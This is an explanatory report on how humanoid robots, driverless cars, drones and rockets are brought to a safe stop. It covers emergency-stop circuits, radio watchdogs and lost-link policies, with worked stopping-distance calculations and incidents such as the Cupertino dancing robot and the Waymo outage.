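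The usual machinery standards assume that a machine is safe once its power is off, so an assessor can concentrate on whether the power will reliably go off. A humanoid robot needs power, sensors and working software to keep its balance, and stopping can itself make it fall. It may tip over if it brakes too hard, and if the command to stop arrives while one foot is in the air, it has to place that foot before it can stand still. Four Siemens researchers named this problem the "fail-passive gap" in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* in August 2026.

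The researchers built a work cell around a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, to find out how much of stopping a humanoid the existing standards could cover. The robot carried a one-inch cube between two points along a conveyor, in a space of 3 by 1.5 metres. The conveyor closed off most of the space, and a light curtain guarded the open side. When somebody crossed the curtain or pressed the emergency stop, a certified safety controller sent a radio command to a program on the robot's computer. The program then had the balancing software bring the robot to a standing halt. A person had to reset the system before the robot could move again.

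| Step of the stop | Time in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Light curtain detects an intrusion | 11 |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 |
| Safety controller runs its program | 15–40 |
| Command travels by radio | 30–39 |
| Robot's computer receives it | 5–20 |
| Robot comes to a balanced standstill | 300–1,000 |

The researchers measured the last step, 0.3 to 1.0 seconds, on video. Adding the slowest value for each step gives their worst-case response time of about 1.1 seconds if the radio works. If the link fails, the watchdog may wait up to 192 milliseconds before it acts, which raises the total to about 1.27 seconds. The researchers also cut communications in four ways, three times each, and the robot stopped in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time without falling. Twelve successes are too few to show that falls are rare. Even if the robot fell in one stop out of five on average, it would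 complete twelve in a row without falling about 7 per cent of the time.

The standard for positioning light curtains uses a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. At that speed, a person could cover nearly 1.8 metres in 1.1 seconds, which is more than the length of the cell's shorter side. The robot might also be walking towards them.

The researchers could assess the equipment up to the safety controller's output. For comparison, they cite a conventional Siemens emergency stop that cuts power through two contactors (heavy-duty electrical switches). Its whole chain has a calculated rate of about seven dangerous failures per billion hours. They have no such figure for the G1 because they could not establish how often its balancing software fails dangerously, and its onboard computer has no safety rating. The paper therefore claims no safety rating for the complete system.

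The paper also doesn't settle which stop category applies. It tentatively compares the standing halt to Category 1, but power must stay on to keep the robot upright. If the power stays on indefinitely, the halt fits the definition of Category 2, which an emergency stop may not use.

### Deciding whether to stand or fall

A robot that is running or in mid-jump may be unable to stop upright. In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) propose that the robot should estimate whether it can do so before it tries. Fifty times a second, their system for the G1 calculates the probability that its stopping routine will succeed and how close the body is to an unrecoverable position. It attempts a standing stop only if both values have been favourable for the last five readings. Otherwise it damps the joints, so that they resist movement without actively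 holding the robot up.

The stopping routine succeeded in 96.4 per cent of 179,650 simulated trials, which started from recorded human movements it had not been trained on. The success rate stayed above 94 per cent at speeds below 2 metres per second and dropped between 2 and 3 metres per second.

A system that decides when to give up on standing can also make the robot fall unnecessarily. In another simulated test with 16,161 stops, 797 would have ended in failure. The system wrongly approved only 31 of those, but it also rejected 1,491 stops that would have succeeded. If every rejection ends in a fall, the robot falls 2,288 times instead of 797. The system then reduces the total harm only if a controlled fall does less than about a third of the harm of a failed attempt to stand. Long and colleagues used simple damping and did not try to design the best way of falling, so their results do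 not show whether a controlled fall meets that condition.

The researchers also made 150 attempts on a real G1. On the hardest of five movements, 28 of 30 attempts failed, while on each of the three easiest, between one and three failed. These results confirm the simulation less firmly than they seem to, because the researchers inferred the falls from the same estimates they were testing, having no record of the robot's pose.

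*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* describes a monitor meant to trigger the stop before the robot reaches a position from which it can no longer stop safely. Such positions were most common while the G1 was picking up or putting down an object. Its feet were typically still, but its arms hit something as they moved to their resting posture. A standing pose that is safe in open space may therefore be unsafe to reach beside a conveyor.

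With data from the real robot, the monitor recognised 94 per cent of the unsafe positions but only 70 per cent of the safe ones, so it would often stop the robot unnecessarily. In simulation, a stricter setting caught more than 99 per cent of unsafe positions but recognised only 62 per cent of safe ones. The paper claims that the result for unsafe positions satisfies SIL 2, an industrial grade of safety reliability. In a separate test at a less strict setting, floors with more grip reduced the monitor's accuracy on unsafe positions from 89 to 75 per cent. Three of the four Siemens researchers who described the fail-passive gap also worked on the monitor, and their later paper is more cautious. It treats such predictions as a way to reduce the risk, but not as a guarantee that an assessor could certify.

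### Makers' answers and the ISO standard

Some makers try to control the fall. Neura Robotics' founder, David Reger, told the Wall Street Journal that the company's 80-kilogram humanoid, 4NE1, first tries to recover its balance and, if it cannot, collapses onto itself like an imploding building, which keeps it from toppling across a wide area. But unless the legs fold correctly by themselves, something still has to control the joints during the collapse.

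Other makers avoid legs. Dexmate mounts its robots' arms on a wheeled base that also holds the battery and electronics, which keeps the centre of mass low. "It will not fall," co-founder Yuzhe Qin said in the report carried by Mint. However, a robot that balances on two wheels also falls when it loses power.

Agility Robotics unveiled Digit 5 in September 2026 as a humanoid for work close to people, Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reported. The robot weighs 129 kilograms. As a person approaches, it can slow down, stop, sit or switch off its motors, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *İnsan yaklaşınca irkilen robot tanıtıldı*. Sitting is a better resting state than standing because a seated robot can lose power without falling far. The robot needs working control only for the few moments it takes to sit down. Both accounts rely on the company's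 footage and statements, so they show what Agility intends the robot to do rather than how often it succeeds.

No dedicated safety standard yet covers such robots. According to BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that have to balance, and the one for industrial robots does not cover the risks of moving around. ISO is developing ISO 25785-1 to fill the gap. The committee draft covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. Carole Franklin of the American trade association A3 said in ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it. She expected publication around May 2028, and the Wall Street Journal also gave mid-2028.

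The standard will apply only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it would not cover the humanoid that danced out of control in a restaurant, a mishap the Wall Street Journal described. China has issued six national standards for humanoids that take effect on 1 April 2027. They include a recommended top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). A robot at that speed covers little more than half a metre in 1.1 seconds and moves far more slowly than the simulated robots that had trouble stopping.

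### When the stop needs the part that has failed

If a safe state requires working control, stopping the machine depends on the system that may have failed. For example, someone may press the emergency stop because a humanoid is thrashing about, but the balancing software needed to stop it may be causing the thrashing. A spring-closed brake on a wheeled robot avoids this problem because it closes without software or power.

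Tests on robots that are working properly can therefore make such a stop look more dependable than it is. Suppose a stop works 99 times out of 100 when the control software is working and never when it has failed. If software failures cause half of all emergencies, the stop works in only about half of them, even if the software hardly ever fails in ordinary use. The G1 in the Siemens cell had working balancing software throughout the reported tests, so its stopping times apply when, for example, a person walks through the light curtain, but not when that software fails.

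A machine that needs power and working controls to reach a passive state is more likely to get there if it moves early, while it still has both. A humanoid can sit down at the first sign of a fault, and a multicopter can land while it still has plenty of charge. Stopping early causes more interruptions, many of them unnecessary.

Designers can also have separate equipment carry out the machine's last movement. A drone's parachute needs little more than its own trigger and a small battery. A humanoid needs much more, because a second computer can keep it standing only if the leg motors, balance sensors and power supply work. The second computer may share all of these with the first, and neither can keep the robot upright if a knee seizes or the battery fails. Distance is then the only protection for people nearby. Digit 5 is 1.81 metres tall, so it could fall on anyone within about two metres.

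## Stopping the machine by button or by radio

Once designers have chosen a safe state, people need a way to put the machine into it, usually a button on its body or a radio command. Both are most dependable when they bypass the computer that drives the machine, because a fault in that computer may be the reason for stopping.

### Buttons that bypass the computer

A simple hard-wired emergency stop uses a relay, a switch that an electromagnet holds closed. The motor draws its current through the relay, and the much smaller current for the electromagnet runs through the button. When somebody presses the button, the electromagnet loses its current, a spring opens the relay and the motor loses power. This needs no software, so the button still works if the main computer has crashed or is sending a full-speed command. A broken wire in the button's circuit also stops the machine. A heavy current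 can weld the relay's contacts shut, so industrial circuits such as the Siemens emergency stop use two contactors (heavy-duty relays), either of which can cut the power.

The rescue robot in *Athena*, a 50-kilogram tracked machine from the Technical University of Darmstadt, uses electronic switches instead of a relay. The switches pass current to the motors only while they receive an "enable" signal from a microcontroller, a small computer with a single job. The signal wire runs through the robot's stop buttons, so pressing any of them cuts power to the motors, whatever the microcontroller is doing.

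A third method, Safe Torque Off, leaves the motor controller connected to its power supply but prevents it from sending the switched currents that turn the motor. Bohn and colleagues use this method in their research vehicle ZeloS.

None of these methods brakes the machine, so it also needs a brake that works without power. *OpenPodcar2* (Soni, Waltham and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-driving research vehicle converted from a mobility scooter. The vehicle keeps the scooter's original brake, which grips whenever its current stops. Team Caltech's *Technical Paper* (2003) describes a driverless vehicle in which an electric actuator pulled the brake pedal and a gas spring applied the brake if the actuator lost power.

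### Why a software stop is weaker

A software "stop" command is a message to a program. To stop the machine, the program has to be running, read the message and send the right instructions to the motors. If a fault has frozen the program, it cannot read the message, and the motors keep following their last instruction. Even when a software stop works, it usually leaves the motors powered and the machine able to restart.

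Designers often provide both a software stop and a power cut, because the software stop can be gentler. Spot, for example, has a command that makes it sit down before cutting power. On Athena's handset, the main button cuts the motor power and a second button triggers a "soft" stop that leaves it on. In ZeloS, the user's screen and every part of the driving software can trigger a stop, with Safe Torque Off as a backup.

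A timer can combine the two, as in a Category 1 stop. Suppose a wheeled robot moving at 2 metres per second needs one second to brake to a halt. Pressing its button could trigger a controlled stop by the software and start a separate timer that cuts the power after 1.5 seconds. If the software responds correctly, the robot has stopped before the power goes off. The timer cuts the power even if the software does not respond. Like any power cut, this suits only a fail-passive machine.

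### Why silence must mean stop

A radio handset is safer if it sends "run" many times a second and stops sending when someone presses its button. The receiver's watchdog timer cuts the power if no "run" message arrives within a set time, so a flat battery, a thick wall or interference that blocks the signal also stops the machine. If the handset only sends "stop" when someone presses the button, the same faults can block that message, and nobody finds out until they try to stop the machine.

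Athena's handset sends its messages 20 times a second over two short-range radio links, and about nine times a second over LoRa, a slower system with a longer range. The watchdog cuts the power only if no messages arrive over any of the three links for 300 milliseconds. When someone presses the button, the handset also sends the new button state immediately, so the robot normally stops without waiting for the watchdog. The handset and receiver work at up to about 20 metres through obstacles and more than 70 metres in the open. Their parts cost less than €90.

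A short cut-off time causes needless stops, while a long one lets the machine travel further after the link fails. If a handset with one link sends 20 messages a second and loses a tenth of them at random, a cut-off of 300 milliseconds requires about six losses in a row and would stop the machine needlessly about once every 15 hours. A cut-off of 100 milliseconds requires only two and would do so about every six seconds. Real losses come in bursts, for example when the machine passes behind a wall, so needless stops are more common than in this example. Users may then want a longer cut-off, but a machine moving at 2 metres per second travels 6 metres during a cut-off of three seconds.

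The Darmstadt team measured Athena's radio delay in five conditions and switched the stop 1,000 times in each.

| Condition | Average delay and spread (milliseconds) | Longest delay (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear line of sight, 12 metres | 8 ± 3 | 29 |
| Behind a pillar, 3 metres | 8 ± 5 | 113 |
| Through a closed glass door, 12 metres | 8 ± 4 | 62 |
| Through a stone wall, 12 metres | 33 ± 29 | 128 |
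| LoRa only, clear line of sight, 12 metres | 249 ± 4 | 268 |

At its top speed of 1.5 metres per second, the robot would travel about 40 centimetres during the longest of these delays, and 45 centimetres if it had to wait for the watchdog.

The team timed how long the power took to return after the handset released the stop, although the time from press to power-off matters more in an emergency. They reasoned that stop and release messages take equally long to arrive, and that timing the shutdown would have included the slow fall of the voltage and possibly the watchdog's own cut-off. The results are therefore good evidence of the radio delay but only indirect evidence of how fast the motors lose power. All the tests took place at 12 metres or less, and 1,000 switchings are too few to learn much about rare failures.

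The radio stop also has a weakness that the robot's wired buttons do not, because it relies on the microcontroller to switch off the motors when the receiver passes on the signal. If the microcontroller freezes while sending the "enable" signal, the handset may not work, but the buttons still will.

DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, chose the opposite default for one of the stops in its Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots that explore underground. DARPA's *Transponder and Emergency Stop Integration Guide* (2019) describes a nine-gram receiver that teams had to fit to every mobile robot weighing more than half a kilogram. The receiver starts in the "normal operation" state and leaves it only when a stop signal arrives. The robot then has 30 seconds to halt, and the receiver stays in the stop state until someone resets it.

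With this default, a robot keeps running if the stop signal is blocked. Underground, the opposite rule, stopping whenever contact is lost, could halt a robot at the first bend. DARPA also wanted this stop mainly for after the run, when staff had to enter the course and collect the robots. Teams also had to provide their own wireless stop and put stop buttons on each robot. Even so, staff who sent the signal could not safely assume that a robot deep in a tunnel had received it.

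Halting on the spot may not be the best response for a machine that loses contact in the middle of a road, but the machine should not carry on as if it were still receiving "run" messages.

A machine's wiring also determines what it does by default when a connection is lost. On the scooter that became OpenPodcar2, a middle voltage meant standstill and zero volts meant fast reverse. Without the protection built into the manufacturer's motor driver, a lost connection could have sent the scooter backwards at speed. Soni and colleagues replaced the driver with one that did not use this voltage scheme.

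### The hand on the trigger

A watchdog can confirm that the handset is transmitting, but not that anyone is paying attention. A handset left on a table keeps sending "run" while the supervisor is at lunch. In September 2026, a humanoid robot from the Chinese Academy of Sciences kicked a remote control out of an engineer's hand during a test, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026). A handset that survives such a kick could keep sending "run" from the floor, where the engineer cannot reach its button.

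A dead man's control stops the machine when the person holding it lets go. OpenPodcar2 uses a hand-held trigger on a wire, which the researcher can hold while sitting in the vehicle or walking some distance from it. Releasing the trigger opens a relay in the motor circuit, and the brake then grips. The trigger's switch conducts only while someone squeezes it, so a broken wire has the same effect as letting go.

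The vehicle's control board also cuts the power if its network connections fail. The driving computer can stop the vehicle more smoothly by sending a software stop over the vehicle's own network. Soni and colleagues note that the software stop works only if all the low-level systems are still running, so the trigger is the last resort.

Soni and colleagues give two conflicting descriptions of how the trigger works. In the main text, they write that it cuts the power directly in hardware, independently of the control board's firmware, the program built into the board. In an appendix, they write that the trigger sends a signal to the board, and that the firmware continuously checks for this signal and opens the relay when it disappears. The wiring instructions also connect the trigger to an input on the board. If the appendix is right, the trigger still works when the driving computer crashes,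 but it might not work if the firmware freezes with the relay closed. Anyone who relies on such a trigger should check how it is wired to the motor.

OpenPodcar2 steers itself, but it moves only while a person squeezes a trigger, so that person is still an operator. This suits a research vehicle that always has someone in attendance, but not a delivery company that wants one supervisor to watch four robots, because she would have to hold down four triggers for as long as the robots were moving.

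### Following the machine in another vehicle

The organisers of the first DARPA Grand Challenge, a 2004 desert race for driverless vehicles, kept people close to the vehicles. The April 2003 version of DARPA's *Rules* did not require teams to develop an emergency stop or provide a safety vehicle, and it made DARPA responsible for overseeing every vehicle on the route. McBride, Ivan and colleagues (2008) report in *A Perspective on Emerging Automotive Safety Applications* that two of them served in chase vehicle crews.

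The vehicles of that period failed often enough to justify the effort. McBride and colleagues estimated that their robot could travel about 100 miles between significant failures. At that rate, it had a 27 per cent chance of finishing the 132-mile race in 2005. Five of the 23 finalists finished, or 22 per cent. Many of these failures only ended a vehicle's race, so the figures do not measure how often someone needed an emergency stop.

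A crew that follows such an unreliable vehicle has good reason to stay alert. But if a vehicle fails once in 100,000 miles, a crew that follows it for 132 miles a day could wait about two years for a failure. Few people would stay ready to press the button for that long, and few companies would pay them to do it.

### How far the machine travels first

Even an attentive person cannot stop a moving machine at once. Its stopping distance is *d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is its speed, *t* is the delay before the brakes grip, and *a* is its deceleration, so each part of the delay adds to the distance. Suppose a watcher takes one second to notice the danger and press the button, the radio stop takes 0.3 seconds, as it would if the watchdog had to act, and the brakes take another 0.1 seconds to grip. Then *t* is 1.4 seconds.

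| Part of the stop | Robot at 2 m/s, braking at 2 m/s² | Car at 15 m/s, braking at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Watcher reacts (1.0 s) | 2.0 m | 15.0 m |
| Radio stop acts (0.3 s) | 0.6 m | 4.5 m |
| Brakes begin to grip (0.1 s) | 0.2 m | 1.5 m |
| Machine brakes to rest | 1.0 m | 18.8 m |
| Total | 3.8 m | 39.8 m |

The robot covers about three-quarters of its stopping distance during the delay, and the car covers just over half. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so above about 60 km/h the car travels farther while braking than during the delay.

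Most of the delay comes from the watcher. A radio stop that took 8 milliseconds, as Athena's typically did, would shorten the car's stopping distance by 4.4 metres, while a watcher who reacted in half a second would shorten it by 7.5 metres. Faster electronics help, but keeping the button within the watcher's immediate reach helps more. A watcher who spends five seconds getting the handset out of a bag adds 10 metres to the robot's stopping distance and 75 metres to the car's.

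The calculation also assumes that someone is watching. If nobody is, *t* has no upper limit, and the formula cannot give a stopping distance.

### The dancing robot in Cupertino

In early 2026, staff at a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, struggled to stop a dancing humanoid robot that was knocking plates and chopsticks off a table. When one employee could not pull it away, two more came to help. The robot kept marching in place while they held it, according to KTVU's *Dancing robot won't stop routine at Cupertino hot pot restaurant*. Staff eventually deactivated it, and it froze in the middle of a dance move.

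SFist's *Viral Video of Dancing Robot Going Nuts In Restaurant Was From Cupertino* (2026) reported that one of the three staff members repeatedly tried to shut the robot off with an app. Jacobs's *Watch this restaurant robot malfunction and scatter tableware during live performance* describes her holding on to the robot while apparently searching her phone for the controls. The Daily Beast wrote instead that the staff were fumbling with a remote control. Nobody was hurt.

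The robot may have been working as designed. A restaurant employee told The Mercury News that someone had accidentally started a more vigorous dance (Ngo, 2026, *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware at Haidilao*). Haidilao said in a statement quoted by The American Bazaar that staff had brought the robot closer to the table than usual at a guest's request, and that the robot "was not malfunctioning or out of control". KTVU reported that it was unclear whether a software fault had contributed. By 19 March the robot was back at work and dancing more slowly (ABC7 News, 2026, *Dancing robot restrained by staff at Cupertino restaurant after causing chaos*).

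If Haidilao's account is right, the incident is more worrying for anyone designing an off-switch, because it happened without a technical fault. The staff noticed the problem, decided to stop the robot and took hold of it, but got stuck at the next step of the stop chain, sending the command.

An app is a poor place for an emergency stop. The user may have to unlock a phone, open the app, wait for it to connect, find the right menu and press a button on the screen, whereas ISO 13850 allows only a single action. One online viewer, quoted by Jacobs, asked why the robot had no big red button on its back. The American Bazaar wrote that the robot appeared to be an AgiBot X2, which possibly had a kill switch that the staff did not know how to use. A switch that was hidden or unexplained would have helped them little.

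Three people could hold this robot, but they would have had more trouble with one of the heaviest humanoids, which might also have fallen on them.

### What better design can fix

Designers can solve the problem with the app by putting a large, marked button on the robot and giving a trained member of staff a handset to wear during every performance. Training matters as much as the button, because staff who have practised stopping the robot do not have to look for the button in an emergency.

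A button may also be on the far side of a moving machine from the person who needs it. The robot in the stopping-distance example moves at 2 metres per second, faster than most people walk, so someone on its left has to run round it or step into its path to reach a button on its right. Athena's stop buttons are on its arm, which can reach more than 1.5 metres from the middle of the robot, so a person may have to come within range of the arm to press one.

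Several buttons on one circuit make this less likely. Wiring notes by Overbot, a team that built a driverless vehicle for a DARPA race, describe three emergency stop buttons. The vehicle could not move until someone had released all three, even with the computers out of use. On a robot with arms or legs, designers can place the buttons where a person can reach them without crossing the path of a moving limb, or rely on a handset when nobody should come close.

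Repeated "run" messages largely solve the problem of a handset that goes out of range, because the robot stops when it no longer receives them. Athena's radio covers 20 metres through obstacles, a distance that a robot moving at 6 km/h travels in only about 12 seconds.

Better markings can help bystanders only to some extent. A red button with the word "STOP" is easier to recognise than a recessed switch, yet the escalator riders near Boston did not press a marked one. People may not realise that a robot has a button, may doubt that they are allowed to press it, or may be afraid to approach a machine that is swinging its arms.

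A button or short-range handset doesn't help when nobody who understands the machine is nearby, as is normal for a delivery robot on an empty street at night. The supervisor can then stop the robot only over the mobile network.

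## Making the machine stop itself when contact is lost

When the mobile network between a delivery robot and its supervisor fails, the supervisor cannot send a stop command. The robot then follows its lost-link policy, a response that its designers chose in advance and stored on board. They could not know why the link would fail. The cause might be a gap in coverage, which leaves the robot working normally, or a fault in the onboard computer, which can disable the radio and make the robot steer wrongly at the same time.

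### Five responses to a lost link

| Response | In its favour | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | The machine travels the least distance unsupervised | It may stop in a traffic lane or on a railway crossing |
| Hold position | The link has time to recover | Hovering or circling uses up charge or fuel |
| Return | The machine often comes back into radio range | It may travel a long way, and needs to know where it is |
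| Land | The flight ends while the motors still work | The ground below may be a road or a lake |
| Continue the task | Brief gaps cause no disruption | A faulty machine keeps moving |

Returning home makes sense when distance caused the loss, because going back restores the link and brings the machine to people who understand it. But a straight line home may run through a building that the machine went around on the way out. Retracing the outward route avoids this but can take longer. A headwind also slows the return. A drone that flies at 15 metres per second needs 200 seconds to return from three kilometres away in still air, and 300 seconds against a wind of 5 metres per second. If its designers reserved only enough charge for still air, it will come down a kilometre from home.

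Holding position can only be a first step because the battery eventually runs out, so designers often combine several responses. For example, a drone might hover for 30 seconds in case the link recovers, then fly home, and land wherever it is if its battery gets too low on the way.

The case for continuing is strongest when the machine needs little help. A driverless taxi steers itself, so losing contact with its supervisor removes only a backup. An aircraft that keeps to its agreed route is also easier for air traffic controllers to manage, because they know where it will go and can move other aircraft out of its way. The European Union's machinery regulation largely rules out continuing for the machines it covers, because it forbids them to operate while the supervisory function is inactive.

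### Setting the time limit

The machine must detect that the link is lost before it can respond, which is difficult when the link fails in only one direction. The supervisor's screen may go blank while her console's "all is well" messages still reach the machine, so its watchdog timer never runs out. Designers can prevent this by making the console send those messages only while it is receiving new pictures from the machine.

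A congested network may also deliver old messages late and all at once. In the research vehicle ZeloS, Bohn and colleagues have the central watchdog monitor time-stamped messages so that late messages can be distinguished from new ones.

The designer then decides how long the silence may last before the machine stops. As with a radio handset, a shorter limit causes more needless stops, while a longer one lets the machine travel further before stopping. In an invented example, a car moving at 15 metres per second loses its link 100 times a day, for two seconds on average. If the lengths of these gaps follow an exponential distribution, in which short gaps are much more common than long ones, the share that exceeds a limit of *T* seconds is e^(−*T*/2).

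| Time limit | Distance at 15 m/s before braking | Needless stops per car per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 15 m | 61 |
| 3 seconds | 45 m | 22 |
| 10 seconds | 150 m | 0.7 |

Even with the ten-second limit, a fleet of 1,000 such cars would make about 670 needless stops a day.

The designer can also start from the space available. If the machine must stop within a distance *D*, the stopping-distance formula gives a longest limit of *T* = (*D* − *v*²/2*a*)/*v* − *t*, where *t* is now only the time the brakes take to grip. For a car that has 60 metres to stop, travels at 15 metres per second, brakes at 6 metres per second squared and has brakes that grip in 0.1 seconds, the longest limit is 2.65 seconds.

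The machine can wait longer for contact to return if it slows down first. Suppose the car starts to slow after one second without contact, losing 2 metres per second of speed each second until it reaches 5 metres per second. By the end of the ten-second wait it has travelled 85 metres instead of 150, and it needs only about two more metres to brake to a halt. If the link recovers in the meantime, the car has lost only a few seconds.

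The right time limit also depends on what usually causes the loss of contact. A long limit seems reasonable if the causes are mostly harmless, because a car that needs its supervisor to prevent an accident once in 1,000 hours of driving has a one in 360,000 chance of needing her during a particular ten-second gap. The case for a shorter limit is stronger if even one loss in 1,000 happens because the onboard computer is failing, since that is 360 times more likely than an unrelated emergency during the gap. A map of known coverage gaps can help to distinguish harmless losses from failures. A car that enters a 600-metre tunnel at 15 metres per second can expect to lose contact for 40 seconds, but the same loss on an open street would be a reason to stop.

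### When cars stop too readily

Stopping as a precaution can cause widespread disruption. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, driverless taxis run by Waymo stood in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing, according to Mijares Torres (2025) in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the cars sometimes asked a remote member of staff to confirm that it was safe to go, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Waymo says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and delayed the replies.

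Even when the link is working, a car that waits for a person's reply gets stuck if the person is too busy to answer. Suppose staff can handle 80 requests a minute and 100 arrive each minute. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and the next car to ask will stand still for seven and a half minutes.

Waymo's account gives no figure for the stops. *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, the Ukrainian technology site GSMinfo's summary of a Fast Company investigation, reports that Waymo cars stopped for two minutes or longer almost 1,600 times that day, for a total of at least about 53 hours. People had to move about 60 cars by hand. One car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and another delayed firefighters for several minutes on their way to the burning substation that had caused the power cut. City dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent nearly three hours on the phone.

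Stopped cars also blocked one another. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, staff may then have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the remote assistance system treats each car separately. Someone might clear a car to proceed while another Waymo is still stopped in front of it.

During the power cut, Waymo paused its service and told the cars to pull over and park. It has since begun giving the cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should shorten the queue for staff, but it also means people check fewer of the cars' decisions.

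Another stoppage followed in the Chinese city of Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026, when at least 100 driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped, according to a traffic officer cited in The Express Tribune's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Passengers were trapped for up to two hours, some of them on elevated roads (Gioino, 2026). Caixin Global (2026) reported minor collisions and a suspected system failure that triggered safety stops. Police said nobody was hurt, though online videos showed other vehicles hitting some of the taxis from behind, according to *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026). If a safety stop did halt the cars, each may have worked as its designers intended and still created a new danger on a fast road.

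A car that stands still for too long can also become unable to drive away. After the fireworks in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, crowds and road closures trapped about a dozen Waymo cars, and some stood so long that their batteries ran out, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026). Tow trucks removed several of them. A designer who chooses "halt" for a battery-powered machine therefore has to consider how long it can wait and still drive to the roadside.

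Waymo has had problems both with cars failing to stop and with cars stopping in the way. In May 2026 it recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). In November its cars blocked flooded junctions in San Francisco, and the company paused its service there. Engadget does not link the later stops to the software update that followed the recall, but the two incidents show how hard it can be to keep cars out of floodwater without having them block the street.

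### Self-termination in rocketry

Some machines, such as rockets, are too dangerous to be left to their ordinary controller when something goes wrong. For decades, a safety officer on the ground tracked each launch and could send a radio command to destroy a rocket that strayed. An autonomous flight safety system does the same job on board, without a human command. It has its own position sensors, computers and power supply, so it can keep working when the rocket's guidance fails. Before the flight, engineers load it with rules that define where the rocket may go and which departures from its course are dangerous.

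One such rule uses the point where the rocket would land if its thrust stopped immediately. The system has to act before that point crosses the edge of the cleared area, even though the rocket itself may still be well inside it. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a rocket at height *h* climbing at speed *u* takes (*u* + √(*u*² + 2*gh*))/*g* seconds to reach the ground after its thrust stops, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At a height of 10 kilometres, climbing at 300 metres per second, it would take about 85 seconds. If it is also moving sideways at 200 metres per second, it would land 17 kilometres away.

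In SpaceX's Starship test of 20 April 2023, the rocket left its expected course and its safety system issued a destruct command. The US aviation regulator, FAA (2023), wrote to SpaceX that Starship broke up only after an "unexpected delay", but did not give the length of the delay. Fortune (2023) reported that SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the system took nearly a minute to explode the vehicle, much longer than expected. SpaceX later upgraded the system. The company's accident report, which the FAA accepted, listed 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the system.

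The onboard system therefore detected the problem, reached a decision and sent the command, but the rocket stayed intact. A robot on the ground can fail to stop in the same way, for example if its brakes grip but its wheels slide on ice. Engineers need to time the whole stop, until the machine is at rest or in pieces. The Siemens researchers did this by timing their humanoid's halt on video.

A late break-up also makes the limits loaded before the flight less reliable. If engineers allow two seconds for break-up and the rocket is drifting sideways at 200 metres per second, they need a margin of 400 metres inside the boundary. If break-up takes a minute, the rocket may drift 12 kilometres, which is 30 times that margin.

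Designers can fit a similar device to a drone, with its own satellite receiver, a small battery and a switch that cuts the motors or releases a parachute when the drone crosses a geofence. But a false alarm in the device could hurt someone if the drone is over a city, whereas a rocket can break up over an area that the launch organisers have cleared of people and ships.

### Planned responses that failed

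On 2 August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout helicopter drone lost its link about 75 minutes after takeoff from Patuxent River in Maryland. Its software should have brought it back to base, but it flew the other way, according to FlightGlobal. It travelled 23 miles (37 kilometres) and entered restricted airspace around Washington. CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* reported the Navy as saying it was still about 40 miles from the city. AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* gives the drone's weight as 3,150 pounds (about 1,430 kilograms).

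The Navy blamed a software fault. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) adds that the fault combined with a user's action. The crew got control back by switching to another ground station, which shows that the aircraft could still receive commands after the first station lost control of it. Regaining control took about 30 minutes, according to IEEE Spectrum, and the military came close to sending fighters to intercept the aircraft.

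The Fire Scout's lost-link policy was reasonable, but the aircraft did not follow it. A separate monitor can guard against this by checking whether the response is working. If an aircraft should be flying home but has been getting farther away for a full minute, the return has failed and the monitor can order a landing. At 30 metres per second, the aircraft would have flown 1.8 kilometres the wrong way by then, a small fraction of the distance the Fire Scout covered.

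The US Army lost a drone for much longer. On 31 January 2017, soldiers at Fort Huachuca in southern Arizona lost contact with a Shadow, a 450-pound (204-kilogram) surveillance aircraft. They searched without success, and the Army concluded that it had probably crashed and disintegrated in the area, according to CBS News' *Army drone missing from Arizona found in Colorado*. Nine days later a hiker found it, missing a wing, in a tree about 600 miles away, west of Evergreen, Colorado, as Army Times reported.

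Fortune (2017) called the distance surprising because the Shadow normally has a range of 77 miles, while CBS News gave its range as 134 miles. Both figures are probably how far from its ground station a crew can operate the aircraft. CBS News also reported that the Shadow can stay in the air for eight or nine hours, long enough to cover 600 miles at 67 to 75 miles per hour. The usual range of a remotely controlled machine is therefore a poor guide to how far it may travel without control. The first reports did not explain why the Shadow flew to Colorado or what its lost-link policy was.

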